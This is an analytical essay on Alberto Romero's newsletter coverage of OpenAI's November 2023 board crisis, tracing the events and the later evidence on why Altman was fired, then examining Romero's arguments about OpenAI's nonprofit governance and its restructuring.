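# Alberto Romero's commentary on the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

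## The five days at OpenAI and the articles Romero wrote about them

Alberto Romero writes The Algorithmic Bridge, an independent newsletter about artificial intelligence. In November 2023 he published five articles on a crisis at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday and agreed to take him back by the following Tuesday night. Romero wrote as an outsider, mostly from other people's reporting, and the facts often changed between articles. He has written about the episode again since, and his view of Altman has hardened.

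In his newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge, Romero describes himself as "a writer who once tried to be an engineer." Subscribers pay for the newsletter, which carries no advertising or sponsorship. He began it in June 2022 as a side project alongside his Medium posts, as he recalled in *The Algorithmic Bridge in 2022*, and a year later it had almost 13,000 subscribers. In the newsletter's *Year One* review, he looked back on twelve months of fighting AI "overhype" and promised more optimism in the second year, when he wrote the OpenAI articles.

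### Who controlled OpenAI

In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled its capped-profit company, a subsidiary created in 2019 that limited what investors could earn. The board could also dismiss the company's chief executive.

Six people sat on the board that November. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* noted that the board had been more business-minded until the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman left in March. The independent directors needed one of the insiders for a majority, and Sutskever sided with them.

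### From Friday to Tuesday

*Why OpenAI Fired Sam Altman* reproduces Brockman's own account of the firing. At noon on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman. Sutskever told Altman that he was being fired and that the news would go public very soon. At 12:23pm Sutskever sent Brockman a link to another call, where Brockman learned that he was losing his board seat but keeping his job.

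OpenAI published its announcement at about the same time. In the text, which TelecomTV reprinted as *OpenAI announces leadership transition*, the board wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board." It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and promised a search for a permanent one. Murati had known since the night before, but Microsoft, OpenAI's largest strategic shareholder, had only just heard. Brockman resigned the same day. O'Brien (2023), in *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, reported his statement that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened." Three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor, told associates that they had resigned too.

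By Saturday evening the board was under pressure to reverse its decision. Fortune (2023) reported that a campaign by angry investors had brought Altman close to reinstatement. According to the chronology in Romero's *Three Interesting Predictions on How the OpenAI Crisis Will Impact the Future*, employees were also pressing the board, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, led the negotiations.

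The talks failed on Sunday when the directors refused Altman's demands that they reinstate him and resign. They then replaced Murati, who had been trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder and former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch. But Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the affair.

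On Monday 20 November, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group inside Microsoft. The employee letter followed within hours. Its signatories told the board that it was "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and that they could not work for people who "lack competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees." In a passage quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, they also complained that the directors had replaced the interim chief executive within two days of the firing, after OpenAI's managers had worked around the clock with the board on a compromise.

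The signatories first wrote that they "may choose to" resign and join Microsoft, which had promised jobs for all of them, but then that they would do so "imminently" unless the board met their terms. They demanded that all the current directors resign, that the board appoint two new lead independent directors "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd," and that it reinstate Altman and Brockman.

Sutskever and Murati both signed the letter. About an hour before Sutskever signed, he had written on Twitter, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." Fortune (2023) noted that he had played a starring role in the firing and was now threatening to quit over it.

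The number of signatures rose all day. Romero first reported 500, and *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit* (Zahn, 2023) reported nearly 600. Romero then updated his figure to 715, which he called "almost 95% of the company," though he put the staff at about 770 in the same sentence, which makes it about 93%. Tech Brew (2023) also reported that 95% of roughly 770 employees had signed by Monday evening, which would mean some 730 people. The error is small, since on either count fewer than 60 people had not signed. A few lines later, Romero wrote more loosely of "the overwhelming support of the entire OpenAI staff." This treats a signature as proof of support for Altman, a reading he later gave up.

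On Tuesday morning Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, offered matching pay to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow Altman. At ten that night, Pacific time, OpenAI announced "an agreement in principle" for Altman to return, in a post quoted by Fortune (2023). The new initial board would have three members: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo.

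The staff got only some of what they had asked for in the letter. D'Angelo, one of the four directors who had fired Altman, stayed on the board. Taylor joined it, but Hurd did not. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. In messages to the company on 29 November, Altman and Taylor confirmed the new board and Murati's return to her old post. Altman also welcomed back the three researchers and told staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

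### What Romero published, and when

*Why OpenAI Fired Sam Altman* appeared on Saturday 18 November, the day after the firing. *The OpenAI Drama Confirms an Open Secret* followed on the 19th and *Three Interesting Predictions* on the 20th. *Making Sense of OpenAI, Sam Altman and the Non-profit Board* is undated. Romero wrote it after the agreement on Altman's return and probably before 29 November, because he still expected Microsoft to get a seat on the board, a question OpenAI settled that day. He called it his "fifth and final article" on the affair and linked to the other four without printing their titles, and one of them remains unidentified.

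The 18 November article and the closing essay are free to read in full, but only paying subscribers can read past the openings of the 19 and 20 November articles.

The 18 November article largely compiles public statements and other people's reporting. Romero quoted OpenAI's announcement, Altman's farewell tweet and Brockman's timeline. His account of the researchers' resignations came from The Information, a technology news site. His explanation for the firing came from Kara Swisher, a veteran technology reporter whose sources described a conflict between profit and speed and caution about both. He was open about relying on others and claimed no sources of his own. He separated the reported material from what followed with the words "Those are the facts."

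Romero then listed nine groups of questions about OpenAI's future products, Microsoft's mood, open-source AI, rival laboratories and the start-ups that build on OpenAI's models. He asked whether Altman and Brockman would sue or found a competitor. He offered no answers and said he would write about the questions over the coming days and weeks. This format suited the story, since most forecasts would have been wrong by Monday. But he treated Swisher's account as a premise when he asked what employees would do, describing the firing in passing as "a clash between safety and advancement." The Columbia Journalism Review recorded other theories from those weeks, including a secret technical advance and simple infighting among directors.

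In his next article, *The OpenAI Drama Confirms an Open Secret* (2023), Romero expected investors and employees to force Altman's return, and he argued that this would show money to be the real power over OpenAI. He worded this conditionally because the return was "yet-to-be-confirmed." When the talks collapsed, he added a note below the opening paragraph saying that Altman would join Microsoft instead of returning and that the arguments were "valid anyway to the degree they can be." Altman returned to OpenAI two days later, as Romero had first expected, but the incorrect note is still in the article. The headline claim, that the drama "finally defeats the AGI dream," was not conditional. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

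On Monday the 20th Romero dropped his regular weekly news column, because, as he explained a week later in *Weekly Top Picks #53* (2023), the crisis "was still unfolding." *Three Interesting Predictions* took its place. Its free part contains the day-by-day chronology, which he promised to keep updating, and the three themes he meant to take up:

- AGI against "industrial AI"
- the established AI companies against start-ups
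- AI safety and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend

The predictions are behind the paywall. Before it, Romero twice told readers to take what followed with "a huge grain of salt" and said that not even Altman or Nadella knew the answers. He asked whether work with no commercial return, such as interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), would now lose out to products, and whether the AGI dream had died.

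Romero also revised his views as events unfolded. On Saturday he wrote that Sutskever "seems to be the main decision-maker behind the firing." By Monday, after Sutskever's public apology, he conceded that people had "perhaps wrongly accused" him, which was sensible given the evidence he had. He was less careful about Microsoft. He thought Nadella had apparently made "a brilliant business move" that kept the partnership with OpenAI and captured the value the firing seemed to have destroyed, and he asked whether Microsoft had in effect acquired OpenAI for free. He added, citing The Verge, that Altman's move to Microsoft was not a done deal. The move fell through, and Microsoft's new research group lost its two leaders before it had properly begun.

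After the agreement Romero put the same update at the top of both the 18 and the 20 November articles. He left the original text standing below it, which makes it easy to see what he had believed on each day. The update bears the heading "Tuesday Nov 22nd," a date that did not exist in 2023, when the 22nd was a Wednesday. The announcement came late on Tuesday in California and early on Wednesday further east, which probably explains the mix-up. Otherwise the update is mostly sound. Romero listed the six old directors and the three new ones correctly. (Monday's chronology had spoken of a "4-member" board, counting only the directors who did the firing.)

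He also reported that Altman had agreed to an investigation of the firing, and that no deal would have been possible without it. OpenAI announced an independent review on 29 November, and on 8 December Taylor named the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. Neither Altman nor Taylor described the review as a condition of the deal, so OpenAI's own statements don't support that part of Romero's report.

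In *Making Sense of OpenAI*, which Romero called "a calmer reflection," he moved from chronicling events to defending OpenAI and Altman, and he put the blame on promises the founders had made at the start. He was still cautious on some points. He asked whether Altman's decisions were the best ones for such a company, and whether the board had been trying to gain power or to limit Altman's, and answered "I don't know" to both questions. But with the crisis over, he was more willing to make predictions. He expected the remaining loose ends to resolve themselves "promptly and quietly" and the board to grow to as many as nine seats, with at least one for Microsoft.

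### The seat Microsoft did not get

Romero had also made the Microsoft forecast in his update, where he reasoned that a board seat would represent Microsoft's interests or give it enough oversight to avoid another surprise, something Nadella had told Swisher he wanted.

On 29 November Altman and Taylor announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board. NDTV explained that an observer could attend meetings and see confidential information but could not vote on anything, including the choice of directors. This was perhaps enough for Nadella's purpose, since Microsoft would be hard to surprise with someone in the room. But it gave Microsoft no formal power to stop the board from firing Altman again, a power that a reader of Romero's update could easily have expected it to have.

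Microsoft held the observer seat for about eight months. On 9 July 2024 it wrote to OpenAI that it was giving up the role with immediate effect, citing "significant progress" by the new board, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024). Antitrust scrutiny was another possible motive. Axios pointed out that the move removed a possible objection for regulators, and Chan (2024) also mentioned the scrutiny in the headline *Microsoft resigns from OpenAI board as antitrust scrutiny intensifies*. The board had meanwhile grown, as Romero expected, and Altman was a director again. Bloomberg had reported the week before that OpenAI planned to give an observer seat to the Apple executive Phil Schiller, but a source told Axios that OpenAI no longer planned to have observers after Microsoft left.

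## Romero's explanation of the firing as a clash between safety and profit

OpenAI's directors gave no examples to support their complaint about Altman's candour, and other people soon supplied explanations of their own. Most of these come down to one of three, which commentators often run together:

- A dispute over safety and speed. The directors thought Altman was developing or selling AI faster than was safe. The best evidence would be a particular model, release or research plan that they had objected to beforehand.
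- A loss of trust. The directors no longer believed what Altman told them, whatever they thought of his plans. Evidence for this would be specific misleading statements, and signs that the directors knew about them when they voted.
- A struggle for power. Altman and his opponents were competing for control of the company. Timing matters most here, because the directors would have acted once they had the votes, with or without a new incident.

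More than one of these explanations can be true. A director might stop trusting a chief executive because of something he said about safety, and then have to wait for a majority before acting.

### How Romero's account changed

Romero's 18 November article in The Algorithmic Bridge contains all three explanations. It includes the board's complaint about candour and Swisher's report that profit and speed conflicted with caution. The third explanation, a power struggle, comes from Swisher's sources, who told her that Sutskever was at the centre of the affair after growing tension with Altman and Brockman "over role and influence."

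Romero wrote that Swisher had "scooped the reason" for the firing, but he described that reason as "a clash between safety and advancement," which left out the power struggle. A passage he quoted from The Information gave the safety account some support by linking the researchers' resignations to old divisions over safety practices. But Swisher's sources were anonymous, and they disagreed about whether the firing was a coup or the right move. One reader commented under the article that "AI safety won over AI progression/profit," which fairly summarizes what Romero had led readers to believe.

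Romero soon qualified this explanation. In an update added after Altman's return, he wrote that the directors had been divided for months and that the cause seemed to be "a compendium of many things, instead of one big reason."

In his closing essay for The Algorithmic Bridge, Romero returned to a milder version of the safety explanation. He suggested that small disagreements had perhaps existed from the start and grown with ChatGPT's success. He noted that Altman and Sutskever had very different backgrounds and so approached AGI differently. He also argued that the directors had no financial incentive to fire Altman, so "the only explanation" was that they had acted for the mission.

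That doesn't follow, because people also fight over influence and old grievances, as Swisher's sources had suggested in this case. Romero himself seems to have been unsure. In the same passage he wrote that both sides had acted in self-interest, and he left open whether the directors wanted power or wanted to limit Altman's. His point about the money was better supported, at least for Sutskever, who held OpenAI equity and stood to lose if the company collapsed.

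### The evidence for a loss of trust

WilmerHale's lawyers reviewed the firing by interviewing dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reading more than 30,000 documents. In the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, they concluded that a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman had led to the firing. They ruled out concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and its statements to investors, customers or business partners. This contradicted the account Romero had adopted from Swisher's sources, who had pointed to the speed of development.

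OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted that OpenAI did not publish the report itself. The public has only a short summary from the company Altman runs, issued by a board that had just declared full confidence in him. The summary may well be accurate, but outsiders cannot check how the lawyers categorized the directors' complaints.

WilmerHale found that the announcement of 17 November "accurately recounted" the old board's decision and its reasons, which means the directors did act because they thought Altman had not been candid. The finding doesn't settle whether they were right. The lawyers came closest to a verdict on Altman when they said his conduct "did not mandate removal," which could describe someone who had done nothing wrong or someone who had misled his board in ways that fell short of a firing offence.

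Sutskever later gave much more detail. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company and Altman in 2024 for abandoning its nonprofit commitments, and on 1 October 2025 lawyers in the case questioned Sutskever under oath. He described a 52-page memo he had sent to the three independent directors, at their request, before the firing. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo, who wanted to know if he had screenshots. On the first page Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying," of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He told the lawyers he had thought dismissing Altman was the right response.

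The memo was largely secondhand. Sutskever said most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and that he had believed what she told him without checking. He had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences he described, because it "didn't occur" to him. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to some of them, but did not know whether anyone had. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge." The memo is therefore good evidence of what the directors had read when they voted, but much weaker evidence that Altman did what Sutskever accused him of.

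Musk's case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, and the jury heard from three of the four directors who had fired Altman. Toner said in video testimony that there was "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). This is close to Romero's "compendium," but the items are different. Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to board oversight. McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behaviour and of "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

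Both women lost their board seats over the affair, and Musk's lawyers had good reason to emphasize their evidence. But the women had made the complaint before the trial, in a joint statement in March 2024. Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024) quotes the statement, in which they said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable."

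Sutskever testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, which gave him a reason not to damage the company, but he also runs a rival, Safe Superintelligence. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he had collected evidence against Altman for about a year. He had claimed less in his earlier deposition, where he said that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and that the directors had asked him to collect the screenshots after they had begun discussing the removal.

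Altman denied being dishonest. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo began his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman replied. When Molo told him that people he had done business with had called him a liar, Altman said he had heard people say that.

A month before this testimony, the New Yorker published Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation of Altman. In a thread quoted in International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Farrow wrote that they had interviewed more than 100 people. Their documents included Sutskever's memos and, as Tech Brew reported, over 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who once led safety work at OpenAI and now runs its competitor Anthropic. Semafor's *New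 Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quoted them describing the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations."

Sutskever's memos appear both in the New Yorker and in court, but they are a single piece of evidence. Amodei's notes are separate evidence. He left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic almost three years before the firing, so his notes suggest that distrust of Altman among senior staff began years before 2023, though they also come from one of Altman's main business rivals.

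### Why the directors connected candour with safety

WilmerHale ruled out product safety as the cause of the firing. The former directors kept bringing up safety when they explained why Altman's honesty mattered, which is compatible with that finding. Because a board doesn't run a company day by day, the directors of the OpenAI charity relied on Altman to tell them what was going on, and they had to judge from that whether the company was still serving the mission. If they couldn't believe him, they couldn't do this job, even if every product he had released so far was safe.

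McCauley made roughly this argument in her testimony. She said she had once been "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's structure because its designers meant it to withstand pressure from investors. But it depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. The Mendocino Voice reported that she was losing confidence in the board's oversight of the for-profit company just as she expected the stakes for AI safety to get "a lot higher." On her account, the directors fired Altman because they did not trust him, and the direction of the technology made that lack of trust urgent.

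One episode shows how hard it is to separate the two. A section of Sutskever's memo dealt with whether GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI announced in November 2023, had to be reviewed by the company's internal deployment safety board. Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about this. Molo went further at the trial, contending that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one.

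Nobody has established this. Sutskever heard the story from Murati and never asked Kwon. He said in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. Still, the directors knew of the accusation when they voted. It could be about honesty, if the problem was what Altman told Murati, or about safety, if the problem was a skipped review.

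David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, said that if Molo's version were true, no board could accept the conduct, even if the model turned out to be harmless. WilmerHale's lawyers may have reasoned the same way and counted the episode as a matter of trust, but there is no way to tell without the full report.

None of this makes "a clash between safety and advancement" an accurate description of the firing. The phrase implies that the directors wanted to go slower and Altman faster, but none of the three who testified is reported to have given this as the reason. According to Tech Brew's summary, the New Yorker investigation argues that OpenAI abandoned its safety-first mission as it grew and that Altman repeatedly put safety commitments second. But that criticism concerns the company's direction over many years, and the directors could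 have fully agreed with it and still voted for other reasons.

### Votes and influence on the board

The power struggle that Swisher's sources described has more support than Romero gave it at first. Sutskever agreed in his deposition that he had been waiting for a time when the board might replace Altman. He needed a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam," and he thought the idea wasn't feasible until several directors left in quick succession. He also hid the memo from Altman because he believed Altman would "find a way to make them disappear" if he learned of the discussions. This timing is consistent with a contest for control, though someone with an honest grievance would also have needed the votes.

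In October 2023 Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as critical of OpenAI and full of praise for Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. A month later he and Toner both voted to fire Altman. These events are hard to reconcile with a division into two settled camps, one for safety and one for profit.

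Personal rivalry was also involved. One of Sutskever's complaints in the memo was that Altman had told him and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run, and had set them against each other. Sutskever called this lying, but the dispute was also about his own standing at OpenAI.

On the question Romero left open, the evidence suggests that the directors wanted to limit Altman's power more than to gain any themselves. None of them took over as chief executive. Over the weekend they discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, and Sutskever recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" of this than he was. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Directors who wanted to run OpenAI themselves would have been unlikely to consider such a merger. They may have considered it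 because they thought a company with a stronger reputation for safety would run OpenAI better. The talks are probably the best evidence for the safety account, even though they took place in the day or two after the firing.

### "Nothing wronger than usual"

Romero wrote in his closing essay that, as far as he could tell, neither Altman nor the board had done anything wrong that weekend, or at least "nothing wronger than usual." He was right to add the caveat, since he did not know about the memo. He pointed out that the board had given no examples of malfeasance and had said that malfeasance was not the reason. But the board had publicly accused Altman of not being candid, and ruling out malfeasance does not rule out a lack of candor. Without examples, Romero could have said that nobody outside knew whether Altman had done anything wrong, but he went further and cleared him.

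He was also kinder to the board than he had been on 18 November, when he called the firing "awkwardly-executed." WilmerHale later found that the directors had acted in haste, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. But WilmerHale accepted that the directors had the authority to dismiss Altman, and according to OODA Loop, Taylor told reporters that the board had acted in good faith.

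Given what is now known, it is hard to defend the judgment that both sides' conduct was business as usual, even for Silicon Valley. Either the accusations were true and Altman had misled his colleagues and his board for years, or they were false and the directors had fired a chief executive over claims they had barely checked.

### The loose ends

When Romero predicted that the affair would end quietly, he was referring mainly to the investigation. He added that it would reveal only things that had been going on for months or years and were "new only for outsiders."

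For a few months this looked right. WilmerHale finished its review in about three months, and OpenAI released only the summary. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) described the board as trying "to close the door" on the episode.

By May 2026, lawyers were questioning former directors about the firing in front of a jury, and internet users were joking about Altman's text messages from that weekend. He had asked Murati whether things were going "directionally good or bad," and she had answered, "Sam this is very bad." The Philadelphia Inquirer said in *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) that Altman had "hardly emerged unscathed," although his side won.

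The victory did not clear him of lying to the board. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims as untimely (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit*). According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit and did not rule on the allegations themselves.

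Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The trial court heard testimony about Altman's honesty but made no finding on it. Even a ruling on the merits might not have settled whether Altman was honest with his directors, because Musk's claims were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

Romero was partly right that people inside OpenAI would already know about the revelations. According to Reuters, Sutskever and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time." Amodei's notes were even older. But few insiders knew all of it. Sutskever had shown the memo to the independent directors and probably to Murati, and he had taken care to keep it from Altman.

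Romero also predicted in the essay that more people would side with the board after the investigation, "if we ever get to know what really happened," and he later did so himself.

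## What Romero thought the crisis showed about OpenAI's governance

Romero's article of 19 November and his closing essay are mostly about OpenAI's structure. In the article, he argued that whoever pays for AGI will control it, regardless of any charter. In the essay, he argued that OpenAI's founders had caused their own trouble by promising to benefit all of humanity.

### A charity in charge of a company

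Romero called OpenAI's structure "convoluted and rather ingenious." A for-profit subsidiary would raise the billions of dollars that AGI required and spend them on computing power and engineers. The nonprofit board would own and control the whole enterprise and serve humanity ahead of investors. It could dismiss the chief executive, as Altman had told the journalist Emily Chang earlier that year. The board would also decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology, so that decision could cut OpenAI's most important backer off from the company's most valuable work.

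The structure dates from 2019. OpenAI (2024) later explained that it had raised $137 million in cash donations and had come to think AGI would take around $10 billion, so it let investors in under certain conditions. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter from a coalition of legal scholars, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, describes those conditions. Investors and staff signed agreements that OpenAI's charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake." Only a minority of directors could hold such a stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. In May 2023, Altman described the main safeguards in testimony to the US Senate and said they kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission.

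*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, adds that investors accepted a cap on profits of up to 100 times their investment. It also says that if the directors of such a charity neglect its mission, usually only a fellow director or a state attorney general can sue them.

Romero's word "own" was too strong, because the nonprofit's power came from legal control. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites 2023 reports that put the nonprofit's equity at about 2%, although the nonprofit was also entitled to all profits above the caps.

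Romero saw an obvious conflict in the design. The company might decide that it had to raise an arbitrarily large amount of money to reach AGI, while the board might think this would tie OpenAI too closely to powerful investors. He thought the crisis had shown what would happen then. "Well, now we know," he wrote. This assumes that the directors fired Altman over money and growth, but they have since spoken mainly of lost trust. His argument holds even if that assumption is wrong, because it depends on how the fight ended.

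### The argument that funders will control AGI

The argument of 19 November runs roughly as follows:

1. Building AGI takes many billions of dollars.
2. The people who supply the money gain leverage, because they can withhold it.
3. No charter or board can cancel that leverage.
4. AGI will therefore serve whoever pays for it.

OpenAI would not dispute the first step. In a letter to staff that OpenAI (2025) published, Altman wrote that making the company's services broadly available already required hundreds of billions of dollars and might one day require trillions. The second step is also plausible. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* quotes Altman telling an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

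The third step is harder to establish. The directors' only answer to any threat from investors was to let the company fall apart. Toner's critics called this idea nonsense, but Romero defended it in his closing essay and asked readers to imagine the same choice with nuclear weapons. In November 2023 it would have achieved little, because Microsoft had promised jobs to the whole staff and much of the work would have moved there. The charter couldn't cancel the investors' leverage in this case, but that doesn't show that no charter ever could.

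Romero was also slow to treat events as evidence against his argument, and he kept to it even when Altman seemed to be joining Microsoft instead of returning to OpenAI. Both outcomes do fit the argument, since either the investors would get their chief executive back or Microsoft, the largest of them, would hire him.

A third possible ending, however, would have been strong evidence against Romero. The directors could have held on with Shear in charge, most of the staff could have stayed, and investors could have kept funding a company whose board had just defied them. The crisis was therefore a real test of his argument, and the argument passed. But it was only one test, over five days, at one company that had not built AGI. Romero overstates the result when he calls it "undeniable evidence", especially since he said the conclusion was "certainly not a surprise" to him.

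### The staff and the "superstakeholders"

Investors needed the help of OpenAI's employees to defeat the board. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and without them Microsoft would have gained little more than two executives.

The Harvard Law Review chapter puts this at the centre of its explanation. It starts from "amoral drift," the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for the way market pressure makes companies shed their social commitments. The usual remedy is to give shareholders less power. OpenAI did that, but then gave large financial stakes to its staff and to Microsoft, which supplied its computing power. The chapter calls such people and firms "superstakeholders" because they want profit as much as any shareholder does and can also severely damage the company by leaving. On this account, OpenAI's founders had protected the board from shareholders but not from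 superstakeholders. The chapter concedes that it "can only speculate" about what happened inside the company, but its account fits the known sequence of events better than a story about investors alone.

Romero could reply that he listed engineering talent among the things the billions would buy, and that employees with equity are investors of a kind, though that doesn't settle whether they signed the letter for financial reasons. But engineers are harder to replace than money. A board that the staff trusted might have survived Microsoft's displeasure, and Romero's argument doesn't allow for that possibility.

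Romero's practical advice was for OpenAI to stop claiming to be different. The chapter instead considers paying employees in shares that depend on meeting safety goals, and issuing bonds that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals. It argues that shares that vest after three years will hardly restrain a researcher whose work may turn out to be dangerous decades later, and that few investors want such bonds. It concludes that citizens who take the dangers of AI seriously should not leave them to companies' private arrangements.

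### OpenAI's "original sin"

In his closing essay for The Algorithmic Bridge, Romero traced the trouble to an "original sin" at OpenAI's founding, the promise that AGI would benefit all of humanity. Nobody had forced the founders to make this promise, and Romero thought they made it sincerely, not to attract talent or open doors. But they could not keep it, he argued, and it led them from one mistake to the next. It made them start as a nonprofit, and when they needed Big Tech's money, they had to retreat publicly to the capped-profit company and a partnership with Microsoft.

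After that, he argued, people judged OpenAI by a standard no company could meet. OpenAI received the most criticism, even though Google had fired its top AI ethics researchers, Microsoft had disbanded its responsible AI team, and Meta had quietly done the same that weekend.

Romero was right that donations could not pay for the computing power. He was less convincing about how the trouble began, because a company can promise to benefit humanity without founding a charity. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, found very similar promises at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Google's parent is an ordinary for-profit corporation, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a trust. OpenAI was unusual because it put its promise in a legal form that a state official could enforce.

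The founders had motives besides idealism. In a 2015 email that Not For Private Gain quotes from court filings, Altman wrote that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested a nonprofit whose staff would get "startup-like compensation."

Romero distinguished two possible meanings of "beneficial for all." The first is that AGI would be good for everybody from the start. He believed that OpenAI meant this, and he thought it was impossible. The second is that AGI would benefit everyone at some arbitrarily distant time. But people can say the same of farming, fire and the wheel, so this meaning commits OpenAI to nothing, and Romero dismissed it as "a semantic trick."

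Lawyers read the promise in a third way, as a rule about whose interests the directors must put first when interests conflict. Directors can follow or break this rule in a single decision, whether or not AGI ends up helping everyone. In its charter, for example, OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. Keeping that commitment would hurt investors, but the company could do it.

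Romero missed this reading, and his advice suffers for it. He told OpenAI to drop three things:

- the claim that a nonprofit "owns and controls us," because everyone knew that money ruled the company
- the phrase "for all of humanity," because there are no universal human values
- the air of being the most important people alive

It should become "a common enterprise," he wrote, even if its goal was uncommon, and it should be more candid.

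Dropping the first two claims would have made OpenAI sound humbler, which few people would object to, but it would mainly have helped the company with its critics. Romero expected that nobody could then make "any criticism of substance," apart from comments on method. If a company is doing something dangerous, though, lowering its standards doesn't reduce the danger, and it leaves the public with one less way to complain. A reader who admired the essay made a similar point in a comment, writing that even if the ideal is impossible in practice, it must be better to fail at serving everyone than to succeed at "profitably destroying the world."

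The signatories of the Not For Private Gain letter also made an argument about fairness. They accepted that an ordinary company could in principle build AGI responsibly. But OpenAI had repeatedly benefited from being a charity, and donors who believed in its mission had given it more than $130 million. The signatories argued that it should therefore not be free to discard its charitable structure under the kind of pressure that structure was meant to withstand. This is a better argument than an appeal to ideals because it holds even if the founders were naive, as Romero thought.

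### An "error-correction mechanism"

Altman already had his job back when Romero wrote, near the end of the essay, that the firing was "merely an error-correction mechanism that worked just fine" when judged by the board's mission.

Romero was right in a narrow sense, because the directors could remove the chief executive without asking investors, and they did. But a correction normally has to last. If Altman was the error, the mechanism failed, since he was back as chief executive within five days. If the board was wrong to fire him, the staff and Microsoft corrected that error from outside the mechanism. Altman did lose his board seat, but only until the following March.

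The claim also conflicts with the rest of the essay. If money rules the company, as Romero told OpenAI to admit, then the board can correct only the errors that the people with the money want corrected. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman*, from May 2025, described much the same situation. The nonprofit board could in theory fire Altman again, but Axios thought this extremely unlikely because the board was "now much more tightly under his control."

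### The restructuring

On 27 December 2024, thirteen months after the crisis, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The capped-profit company would become a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The new corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

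OpenAI explained the restructuring by writing that, at this scale, investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness." It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission. These statements strongly support Romero's view. Axios reported that the terms of a funding round led by the Japanese investment group SoftBank also required OpenAI to restructure by the end of 2025.

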